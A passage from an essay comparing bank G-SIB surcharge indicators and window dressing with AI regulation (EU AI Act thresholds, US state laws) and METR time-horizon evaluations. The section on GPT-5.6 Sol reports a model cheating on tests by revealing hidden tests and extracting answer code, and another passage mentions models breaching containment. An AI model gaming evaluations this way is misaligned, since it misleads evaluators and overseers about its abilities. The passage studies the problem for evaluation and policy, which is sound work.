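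The reply is that the bank does more than pass trades along, because it still owes the clearing house if a client defaults. If the bank fails, all its clients need another clearing bank within days, when other banks may be reluctant to take on new business. This harm arises because the bank is hard to replace, which the G-SIB score already covers under substitutability, and has little to do with how complex the bank is. A count of clients, or of the positions that would have to move, would probably measure the harm better than doubling the notional amount.

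### Level 3 assets and the bank's own judgement

Berry and colleagues found no significant year-end dip in Level 3 assets, which is unsurprising because a bank can't easily sell them in December and buy them back in January. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), a proposal to revise the American surcharge, describes these assets as "by definition illiquid and difficult to value".

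That doesn't make the figure objective, because the bank decides both what the assets are worth and which assets belong in the category. The second decision can affect the score more than the first. If the hypothetical bank could justify any value between EUR 19 billion and EUR 21 billion for its Level 3 assets, its choice would move the score by less than 2 points. If it could reasonably argue that the unobservable part of the valuation was insignificant for EUR 5 billion of assets, those assets would leave the indicator and the score would fall by more than 4 points.

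A bank's motives also differ between valuing assets and classifying them. A higher valuation raises both reported profit and the G-SIB score, so the surcharge gives the bank a slight reason not to value assets too optimistically. When classifying assets, the bank has two reasons to report a lower Level 3 figure, which reduces the score and may also reassure investors who distrust hard-to-value assets. Auditors limit how far a bank can act on these motives.

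Berry and colleagues' test couldn't detect this kind of discretion. It detects amounts that fall in December and recover afterwards, but a bank that always favors the same treatment of borderline assets produces no seasonal pattern. To detect such a bank, a researcher would need to compare how different banks value or classify the same asset, and the public reports don't list individual assets.

Regulators could instead score Level 3 assets as a share of the bank's own balance sheet, which would be closer to the Basel Committee's original concern. But a bank could then lower its score by buying government bonds. The Federal Reserve's score for short-term wholesale funding (borrowing from professional lenders that a bank must soon renew) has the same flaw. It measures this funding as a share of risk-weighted assets, so a bank can lower its score by adding risky assets, without borrowing less.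 The Federal Reserve now proposes to drop the denominator for this reason.

### Securities and relabelling

Berry and colleagues found no significant fall in securities, although these should be the easiest of the three indicators to window-dress, since a bank can sell them in an ordinary market and buy them back. One possible reason is that the indicator leaves out most of the very liquid securities, so the rest cost more to trade. A bank that sells a corporate bond in December and buys it back in January pays the dealer's margin twice, and the price may change in between, whereas compressing derivatives avoids both problems.

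A bank can also lower the securities figure in a way that a test for December dips would miss. If the bank declares that it will hold a bond until it matures, and the accountants agree, the bond moves to another category and no longer counts toward the indicator. The bank still owns the bond and might have to sell it in a crisis. Accounting rules make the declaration hard to reverse, so it is unsuitable for lowering the score on a single reporting date, but it can lower the score for years.

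A general problem with indicators is that banks can lower them by moving exposures from a category that counts into one that doesn't. The Federal Reserve warns that a bank can do this with the cross-border part of the American score, which currently leaves out derivatives, by using them to restructure its foreign exposures without lowering its risk. It proposes to count derivatives before subtracting collateral. It argues, much as the Basel Committee does in defending notional amounts, that a bank can do a lot of cross-border derivatives business and still have small net claims.

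### A score with fixed coefficients

American G-SIBs calculate two scores. Method 1 is essentially the Basel score. Method 2 replaces the substitutability category with short-term wholesale funding, and multiplies the other amounts by fixed coefficients instead of dividing them by each year's global totals. The coefficients come from the average of the global totals at the end of 2012 and 2013. Each method produces a surcharge, and the bank has to meet the higher one.

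The two methods can give very different results for the same bank. *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* (Walker, 2026) reports that six American banks face higher surcharges under the Federal Reserve's rules than under Basel's.

The two methods' scores have diverged mainly because of growth. From the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, the combined method 2 scores of the eight American G-SIBs rose by 18%, while their combined method 1 scores fell by 3%. The banks' balance sheets grew quickly after the pandemic began in 2020, but the global totals grew too. Method 1 divides by those totals, which offset most of the banks' growth.

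Between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, total Level 3 assets in the Basel sample nearly doubled, and total notional derivatives rose by about 42% from roughly EUR 503,000 billion. Some of this growth may reflect changes in the sample or the reporting rules. If the hypothetical bank had held the same amounts of both throughout, these two indicators would have contributed about 101 points to its score in 2017 but only 64 in 2024, whereas with fixed coefficients their contribution would have stayed the same.

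The Federal Reserve thinks the fixed version now overstates systemic risk. It argues that systemic risk is "inherently a relative concept", so a bank that grows more slowly than the economy becomes less important even as its amounts increase. It proposes to divide the coefficients for the four categories that method 2 shares with method 1 by 1.2, which matches the gap of about 20 percentage points that has opened between the two methods since 2019. It would then adjust all the coefficients every year for growth in American GDP, including inflation, using a three-year average. If that average fell in a recession, the coefficients would stay the same, so that capital requirements wouldn't rise during the downturn.

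The relative view makes sense for the damage a failure would do to the economy, but it is less convincing for complexity. Lehman's administrators had more than 900,000 trades to sort out, and a higher GDP wouldn't have made the job shorter. Adjusting for inflation alone, which the Federal Reserve also put out for comment, would fit the complexity indicators better, since inflation raises the face value of contracts without making them harder to unwind.

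Dividing by 1.2 would cut these parts of every American G-SIB's score by a sixth without any bank changing its business, so they depend on the chosen scale even though the indicators are measured in a fixed unit.

### Averages and narrower bands

The March 2026 proposal also targets window dressing. American G-SIBs would report nine indicators as averages instead of amounts on a single date. They would average the values for every business day in the quarter for derivatives and securities, and three monthly values for Level 3 assets. The annual score would use the average of the four quarters.

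The Federal Reserve chose daily figures for derivatives and securities because banks can easily manage these amounts on a given date and already keep daily records of them. It expects daily figures to add little for Level 3 assets, which are hard to trade and value, and says banks wouldn't have to revalue them every month just for the report. The monthly average would therefore show changes in what a bank holds, but it could repeat an old valuation three times. The valuations would also still depend on the bank's own judgement.

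Averaging should work well for derivatives, however. If the hypothetical bank cut its notional amount by 13.4% for all of December and let it recover in January, its yearly average would fall by only about 1.1%, and its score by half a point instead of 6. To get the full 6-point reduction, it would have to keep its derivatives book compressed all year, which would also leave its administrators less work if the bank failed.

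Berry and colleagues found a significant December dip in only one of the nine indicators, the notional amount, but averaging only that one would encourage banks to look for the next easiest amount to move. Banks already have daily data for derivatives and securities, so the extra cost of averaging those indicators should be modest. Daily averaging is harder to justify for indicators that are expensive to calculate every day, and the Federal Reserve accepted monthly figures for several of these.

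The rule wouldn't require smaller banks to report daily or monthly averages. The Federal Reserve reasons that these banks have less incentive to manage their figures, since their surcharge doesn't depend on those figures. That is true of a bank far below the threshold for designation, but a bank just under it would have a strong incentive to stay there. The rule would use the average of its four quarter-end figures, so such a bank would have to cut its amounts at the end of each quarter instead of once a year.

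The Federal Reserve also wants to make the steps in the surcharge smaller. Under method 2, the surcharge now rises by half a percentage point with each 100-point band of scores. The Federal Reserve has observed that scores tend to cluster just below the top of a band, especially at year-end, as one would expect if banks cut just enough to avoid the next step. Method 2's fixed coefficients make this easier, because a bank knows in December exactly how much each contract adds to its score. Under method 1, the bank has to estimate global totals that are published much later.

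The proposed bands would be 20 points wide and would add a tenth of a percentage point each:

| Method 2 score | Current surcharge | Proposed surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| 229 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 230 | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 280 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 329 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 330 | 2.0% | 1.8% |

A bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets would need $2.5 billion more capital today if its score rose from 329 to 330, and $500 million more under the proposal. The proposal would remove the large reward for lowering a score that is near a boundary. It wouldn't reduce the average reward for lowering a score, because a bank would cross five times as many boundaries, each worth a fifth as much, so narrower bands can't replace averaging.

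The proposal keeps a rule that makes window dressing more rewarding. The surcharge for a given year is the lower of those the bank calculated in the previous two years, which gives banks time to raise capital or shrink before an increase takes effect. But under the rule as written, a bank with a low score every second year would always face the lower surcharge. Nobody seems to have shown that banks do this, and once the scores use averages, a bank would have to keep its amounts lower for a whole year to do so.

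The Federal Reserve had not adopted the proposal by early December 2026. Schroeder (2026), in *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*, reported for Reuters that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, expected a vote on a separate set of capital rules by the end of the year. Yicai's *美联储鲍曼即将敲定巴塞尔监管方案* (2026) quotes her written testimony that the Fed also expected to finalise the G-SIB surcharge framework soon.

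The banks have been lobbying over the scale as well as the amounts. According to Portfolio.hu's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), the largest banks asked for a calculation that would make them look smaller relative to the economy. Their executives and lawyers no longer expect major changes to the rule's text, the article reports. The rule would take effect two quarters after adoption, so 2028 would probably be the first full calendar year of averages.

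The Basel Committee consulted on averaging for the international score in March 2024. Under its instructions for the end-2025 exercise, banks still report the three complexity amounts as of the reporting date. If the United States adopts averaging first, the method 1 score of each American bank will divide the bank's own yearly average by global totals that mostly add up year-end figures. This alone would raise the hypothetical bank's score by nearly 5 points if its average notional amount were 10% above its December figure. The effect on capital should be small for now, since method 2 sets the surcharge for the six banks in Walker's count.

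### The four tests, one indicator at a time

| Indicator | Fixed unit? | Can outsiders check it? | Hard to move without real change? | Does it track what it stands for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notional amount of derivatives | Yes, but it ignores how long contracts last | The total is public, the contracts are not | No; compression is cheap, and one date is enough | Roughly, for the work of a wind-down; poorly for cleared contracts |
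| Level 3 assets | In euros, but the bank estimates the values | Barely | Yes within a quarter; less so if the bank can reclassify | Best of the three for opacity, though it understates what a crisis makes hard to value |
| Trading and available-for-sale securities | Yes, mostly at market prices | Partly | Fairly, though accounting labels matter | It tracks the risk of a fire sale more than complexity |

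The notional amount is the easiest of the three indicators to define, but also the easiest to change, because a bank can shrink it within weeks by agreement with other dealers. Averaging it over the year would fix much of this weakness. Level 3 assets are slow to sell, but the reported amount depends on the bank's own judgement. No change to the reporting date would fix this, and supervisors would have to compare how different banks value and classify similar assets.

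Adding the three amounts together makes this worse, because a bank can hide growth in one by cutting whichever is cheapest to reduce. At the end-2024 totals, the hypothetical bank could buy EUR 7 billion of hard-to-value assets, cancel 13.4% of its derivatives contracts by compression, and report almost exactly the same complexity score. Winding it down might involve fewer trades, but outsiders would find it considerably harder to value the bank.

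## What AI rules and proposals would count instead

Lawmakers who regulate AI have mostly avoided adding unlike amounts together by relying on one number. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. It puts extra duties on the developers of those that carry what the law calls systemic risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which models belong in this class, starting with the amount of computation used to train them.

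The Act also allows the Commission to consider a model's autonomy and the tools it has access to, so two of the three possible counterparts to the bank indicators are already in European law. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act includes something closely related to the third, the interpretability gap. Neither text specifies a unit for measuring any of the three.

### The compute threshold

Under Article 51, a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. A developer with 10,000 chips, each completing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass the threshold after 29 days of training.

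The lawmakers gave their reasons in an introductory paragraph of the Act, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page. They describe training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", so it is an indicator in the same sense as the notional amount of a bank's derivatives. The total includes the compute for generating artificial training data and for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), so a developer can't get under the threshold by moving work from the main training run into these steps.

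Compute does better than the bank indicators on most of the four tests of a credible measure. It has a fixed unit, and an outsider with access to the chip records or the cloud provider's bills could check it. Window dressing is impossible because the total for a finished model never falls.

It is doubtful whether training compute tracks capability. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance, a model that would have taken 1.6 × 10^25 operations now takes 8 × 10^24 and falls outside the presumption. A developer could also stop training just short of the threshold, much as American banks cluster just below the top of a surcharge band.

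The AI Act also defines the class relative to the most advanced models but sets a fixed threshold, so more and more models will cross it as training runs grow. The Basel Committee avoids this by dividing by each year's totals. The AI Act instead obliges the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary. In a Q&A, the Commission mentions that it could change the value or add further thresholds. The threshold was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026, the date of the legal text on the Commission's *Article 51* page.

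### Designation by judgement

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that its model will meet it. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the notification can be due well before the model exists. In the notification, the developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, despite meeting the condition, because of its "specific characteristics". If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the class.

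The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It then has to consider seven criteria in an annex to the Act, Annex XIII:

| Criterion | What the Act offers as a measure |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) | A count, with no threshold |
| Quality or size of the training data | Size in tokens (word fragments), for example; nothing for quality |
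| Training compute | Operations, or estimates of cost, time or energy |
| Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | No unit |
| Benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its scalability and the tools it has access to | No unit |
| Reach in the EU market | Presumed high at 10,000 registered business users |
| Registered end-users | A count, with no threshold |

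The Act lists autonomy and tools on one line with every other test of what a model can do, but the European Commission's answers to common questions about the Act say that a model's level of autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risk through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Scaffolding, often called a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

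The annex doesn't weight its criteria, so a developer can't calculate whether the Commission will designate its model, whereas a bank can estimate its score from published figures. One advantage is that a developer has no precise number to stay under, but any particular designation is also easier to attack as arbitrary. A developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, while banks get a new score every year without asking.

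Tool access raises a more basic problem, because the Commission designates models, and a model has no tools until somebody connects it to some. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares such a model to a jet engine that can go into many kinds of aircraft. The number of tools is then a bit like the number of seats, which depends on the aircraft rather than the engine. The Commission would have to decide whether to count the tools the developer supplies, the tools customers typically add, or all the tools the model can use.

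### Has anyone used the criteria?

There was no public sign by late November 2026 that the Commission had designated a model on the Annex XIII criteria. The Commission's AI Office had only been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The leading models have also probably all passed the compute threshold, so there is little reason to designate them on the Annex XIII criteria, which is harder.

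The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that when the panel met on 23 November, its members were still working out the scope of their first work on evaluations and loss of control. They had also contributed to questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic after recent incidents. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission could learn a lot about autonomy from the answers, but they will describe incidents and won't provide a scale for measuring autonomy.

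Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that models have become so advanced that they are increasingly difficult to assess. The Commission therefore sent companies guidance on how outside evaluators should assess them. If every company followed it, the results might eventually be comparable.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, has come closer to publishing measures. It assembled a pool of outside experts, who wrote six reports. The European Commission (2025) presented these as help in deciding which models might pose systemic risk. The reports cover compute thresholds, what makes a model general-purpose, when a modified model counts as new, high-impact capabilities, safety benchmarks and reach. None is mainly about autonomy or tools.

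*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) shows how much work it takes to turn a phrase in the annex into a number. It defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, and treats people who use an app separately from access through an API, the interface that lets other software call the model. It proposes that developers above certain thresholds report monthly user counts to the regulator. The measure is meant to be easy for developers to check themselves, which is a lower standard than letting outsiders check it, although the report also discusses estimating reach from public information and surveys.

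The definition works for the harm Röttger and colleagues had in mind, which is bias. Each conversation with a slightly biased chatbot does little, but millions of them could shift public opinion. The definition works badly for agents, because a company might run 5,000 copies of an agent overnight for a single employee, and a count of people would show one user. Röttger and colleagues also don't consider whether a model operates in critical settings such as infrastructure, healthcare or finance. Reach is therefore a good counterpart to a bank's size, but it can't replace a measure of what an agent has permission to do.

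### The code of practice

Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce the risks, and they can show that they comply by following a voluntary code that independent experts drafted. The relevant part is the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

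For each risk, a developer has to consider the possible sources of danger, which the code divides into capabilities, propensities (what a model tends to do, such as making things up) and affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do). Affordances include access to tools, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out, and the degree of human oversight. The same part of the code's appendix also lists a lack of adequate explainability.

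So the code covers autonomy twice, as a capability (the ability to operate without supervision) and as an affordance (the amount of oversight people actually keep). A laboratory test can show only what a model is able to do alone, so measuring how much freedom it has in practice requires records from the places where people use it. A very capable model whose users approve each step has less practical autonomy than a mediocre one that nobody watches.

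Under the code, evaluators should also give the model a harness of tools and scaffolding like the one it will have in real use, because a test without it could understate what the model can do.

However, signing the code does not commit a developer to any particular number. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers, mainly in terms of capabilities, and explains them in its own documents. The tiers should be measurable, but two developers can choose different measures for the same danger. This would be like letting each bank decide what counts as a derivative. The signatories recognise that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge". For example, a developer has to consider whether a lack of explainability adds to a risk, but the code has no standard procedure for working out how much of a model's behaviour the developer can explain.

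### Compute and revenue in American states

California and New York use a higher compute threshold than the EU and add a company-size test. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its heavier duties apply only to those with more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature originally based its coverage on spending on compute, and later amendments brought it close to California's version.

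| Hypothetical developer | EU AI Act | California |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations; revenue of $10 billion | Presumed systemic risk | Not covered |
| Trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations; revenue of $100 million | Presumed systemic risk | Covered, with lighter duties |
| Trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations; revenue of $10 billion | Presumed systemic risk | Covered, with full duties |

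Revenue is a familiar number that auditors check every year, and the revenue test spares small companies paperwork they may not be able to afford. But revenue is a much better measure of a developer's ability to pay for compliance than of the danger of its models. A start-up with rich investors and no product yet could train one of the most capable models in the world and have hardly any revenue. Neither state's thresholds include autonomy or tool access.

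### Three views of what should count

Some people want regulators to consider several indicators because different models cause harm in different ways. Röttger and colleagues argue that a model doesn't have to be near the frontier to do harm through wide use, so a compute threshold can miss it. They don't think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they consider the risks from it to be "almost certainly materialising right now". They propose reach as one criterion alongside compute, capabilities and safety benchmarks. The argument applies equally to tool access, since a less capable model that can move money may deserve more attention than a more capable one that can only answer questions.

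The weak point of this view is the weighting. The Basel Committee's equal weights let a bank offset an increase in Level 3 assets with a cut in derivatives, at a ratio that would be hard to defend, but banks can at least plan around it. An AI regulator would have to invent a similar ratio between, for example, a million users and a model's ability to work alone for a day.

Others would put compute first. In a 2024 paper on training compute thresholds, AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that regulators can know how much compute was used to train a model before its developer releases it, and that outsiders can verify the amount. They would use compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but not as the only basis for deciding which safeguards a developer needs.

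This makes the disagreement with the first group smaller than it looks. Both would evaluate the capabilities of models above the threshold, and both accept that compute is only an approximation. They mainly differ over models below the threshold. A regulator who relies on the filter will miss a low-compute model with a good harness and powerful tools, but without the filter would need another way to choose among thousands of models. The filter is probably right for deciding which models to test first, but it will become less useful as developers get more out of the same compute.

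A third group would regulate the company instead of the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their rules would cover the large companies that develop the most powerful systems, and could identify them by their spending on AI research and development. They think many risks come from what a company does as a whole, including how it uses its own models internally, and that thresholds for individual models go out of date quickly.

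Bank rules offer a precedent for measuring a whole developer instead of each model. The Basel Committee scores an entire banking group, and a bank does not lower its score by spreading its derivatives over more contracts. Under a threshold for each model, a developer could train ten separate models with 9 × 10^24 operations each. The total would be nine times the European threshold, but no single model would cross it.

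However, knowing how much a company spends doesn't help decide which of its models needs testing, or what to test it for. Company-wide triggers make most sense for duties that apply to the whole company, such as security and incident reporting. A regulator would still need something like the bank indicators to distinguish one model from another.

### Possible counterparts to the bank indicators

The pairings in this table are speculative. The AI Act and the code of practice support the idea that tools, oversight and explainability matter, but neither compares models with banks.

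| Bank indicator | Possible counterpart | Who would have the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Notional amount of derivatives | Gross count of an agent's permissions | Mostly the companies that use the agent |
| Level 3 assets | Behaviour that only the developer's own methods can assess | The developer |
| Trading and available-for-sale securities | Actions taken in live systems, leaving out those that are easy to undo | The companies that use the agent, and the operators of the systems it acts on |

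A permission could mean one agent's right to read or change one thing in one system. An agent that can read a mailbox, send messages from it and edit a calendar would have three permissions, and 10,000 copies of it would have 30,000. Like the notional amount, the count would be gross, since it would include permissions that the agent never uses. It would also reflect the work of unwinding them. If the agent misbehaved, somebody would have to revoke its permissions one by one, much as Lehman's administrators had to settle its contracts.

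An agent's operator could replace forty narrow permissions with one administrator account, which would cut the count from 40 to 1 while making the agent more powerful. When banks compress their derivatives, their administrators are at least left with fewer contracts, but compressing permissions this way would make the agent more dangerous. A count that treats all permissions equally would reward this, so each permission would need to be weighted by how much it lets the agent do.

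To apply the idea of Level 3 assets to AI, an auditor could check whether an outsider would be able to reproduce the evidence for each of a developer's safety claims. By the logic of the accounting rule, a claim would count as unobservable if any significant part of its evidence came from tools, data or model internals that only the developer could use. The developer could reduce the number of unobservable claims by giving outside evaluators better access, which is worth rewarding.

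However, a bank has to list all its assets, including those it can't value with confidence, while nobody has a list of everything a model might do. So a developer that made three well-supported claims about its model would look more transparent than one that made fifty and could let outsiders check only forty.

The AI counterpart to the securities indicator rests on the fire-sale argument. Copies of one model may respond in the same way to the same input, so thousands of agents could cancel orders or change settings in a shared system within minutes. Just as the Basel Committee leaves out the most liquid securities, an AI regulator could leave out actions that are easy to reverse. If a company's agents took a million actions a day and people could undo 95% of them, the indicator would count 50,000. Someone would have to define "undo", since a bank can often recall a payment within an hour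 but hardly ever after a week.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The bank indicators describe only the impact of a failure, but autonomy also affects the likelihood of harm. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which one in 10,000 is harmful, and a human reviewer stops nine out of ten harmful ones. One harmful action then gets through every 100 days on average, compared with every 10 days without the reviewer. If damage is noticed after one hour with a reviewer and after ten hours without one, each incident could also be ten times as bad, in which case removing the reviewer multiplies the expected harm by 100.

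The Basel Committee measured only impact, so it could refuse to give careful banks a lower score. A regulator that scored autonomy couldn't refuse a lower score to a developer with good safeguards on the same grounds, and would have to judge whether the safeguards work. Under the AI Act, a developer above the compute threshold can already make this kind of argument by claiming that its model's characteristics make it safe.

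The sample is also much smaller. The Basel Committee compares at least 75 banks, while Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission had sent its safety questions to about 10 companies with the most advanced models. If 75 banks have equal shares of a total and one doubles its amount, the others' scores fall by 1.3%. With ten models, they fall by 9%. A developer could drop out of the class because a competitor released a bigger product. Fixed thresholds would avoid this but need frequent updates. Models also have no financial year-end, so a regulator would have to measure each one at release and again after important changes.

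Finally, a bank knows its own contracts, but a developer may not know what its customers have connected to its model or how closely they supervise it. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, it may not even know who the users are. Regulators could ask the users to report, but they would then collect figures from thousands of companies instead of about ten. Without information from users, the developer can report only how the model performs in tests, with tools and a harness it has chosen.

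## Tests of how long AI agents can work alone

The best-known test of what an AI agent can do alone measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calls the result a time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models, at around 50 minutes. They also found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

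The EU's criteria for designating models mention autonomy but give no unit for it, and a time horizon would supply one. Hours are easy to understand, and METR doesn't sell models. The time horizon is probably the closest to being ready for use of all the possible AI counterparts to the bank indicators.

### From timed tasks to one number

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. According to its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the length of the task. If one person needed 2 hours and another 8, the task would count as 4 hours long.

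METR then tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, so that it can choose which harness to connect the model to and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Next it runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. A program can score the results because the tasks have clear criteria for success, and human reviewers check any runs that look like cheating. In theory the thousand or so runs take about a day, but equipment breaks and tasks need repair, so the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

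Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. If L is the length of the task and H is the 50% horizon, the curve has this form:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (L ÷ H)^s)

The number s controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When a task's length equals the horizon H, the formula gives 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. If H is 12 hours and s is 1, a 3-hour task has a success probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 80%, so the model's 80% horizon is 3 hours.

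By the same formula, this model would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 7 minutes. METR publishes the 50% and 80% horizons but not the 99% horizon. Measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised probably cares most about the 99% horizon.

A 50% success rate can also be an average of tasks a model always completes and tasks it always fails. METR looked at how GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a model with a modest horizon can be completely reliable at certain tasks, and a regulator would want to know whether any of those are dangerous.

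### Too few long tasks

In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models (METR 2026). The table gives some of the results, with METR's 95% confidence intervals. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out later, is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026), a post by a METR employee.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
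|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, so the January values are no longer exact. But the main pattern is still that the intervals become very wide for the strongest models. Cotra herself doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

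The intervals are wide because the strongest models fail at too few of the tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and relied on estimates for the other 26.

A few tasks can change the estimated horizon by many hours. Suppose, as a simplification, that all 31 long tasks took exactly 8 hours, that s was 1, and that these tasks alone determined the curve. A model that completed 60% of them would have a horizon of 12 hours. Completing about three more tasks would raise its success rate to 70% and its horizon to nearly 19 hours, and another three would raise them to 80% and 32 hours.

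On 8 May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Adding more long tasks would help. When METR enlarged the set in January, it roughly doubled the number of long tasks, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But long tasks require a lot of expert time. Timing three people on each of 30 tasks that take a working week would alone take 3,600 hours, or about two years of one expert's time.

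METR has since added tasks that it expects would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. METR doesn't seem to think that this has solved the problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote its report on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

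### Three readings of one model

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, cheating was a bigger problem than the shortage of long tasks. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

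METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

Suppose a regulator put time horizons into the bank formula, where each complexity indicator has a weight of 6.67%, and Sol had four rivals with horizons of 10 hours each. On the first reading, Sol's 11.3 hours would be 22% of the 51.3-hour total, which is worth 147 points.

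| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon (95% interval) | Points | Points at the ends of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 147 | 74 to 333 |
| Discarded | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 426 | 164 to 664 |
| Success | more than 270 hours | at least 581 | – |

For a bank, 147 points would mean 1.0% of extra capital, 426 points would mean 2.0%, and 581 points would put it in the top bucket, which is empty. So the model's bucket would depend mostly on how the regulator scored cheating.

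The decision would also affect the rivals, because the score is relative. Each rival would have 130 points on the first reading, just enough to put a bank on the list, and only 22 on the third. A developer could fall out of the class because METR changed its decision about a competitor's cheating.

None of the three readings is clearly right. Treating cheating as failure keeps it from raising a model's score, but finding a hole in the test environment takes skill, and a regulator might worry more about a model with that skill than about one without it. This rule also gives a lower score to a model that cheats on a long task than it would have earned by solving the task honestly, even if it was able to do so. Counting cheating as success can overstate a model's ability, since finding the answer key is little evidence of what the model can do when there isn't one.

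METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion is probably sensible, but METR reached it by judgement, and a developer facing expensive duties could easily dispute it.

A regulator could dampen the swings by scoring the logarithm of the horizon, so that each doubling counted the same. Sol would then score 139, 211 and at least 252 points on the three readings if the horizons were measured in hours, but 135, 164 and at least 183 if they were measured in minutes. Shares of logarithms depend on the unit, and there is no good reason to prefer hours or minutes.

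A simple threshold would work better. If the law gave extra duties to every model with a horizon above 10 hours, Sol would be in the class on all three readings, although the lowest interval extends down to 5 hours. The regulator could no longer rank models within the class, but the measurements don't support much of a ranking.

### Whether an hour is a fixed unit

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for the model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and recalculated the horizons of 26 models on the 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

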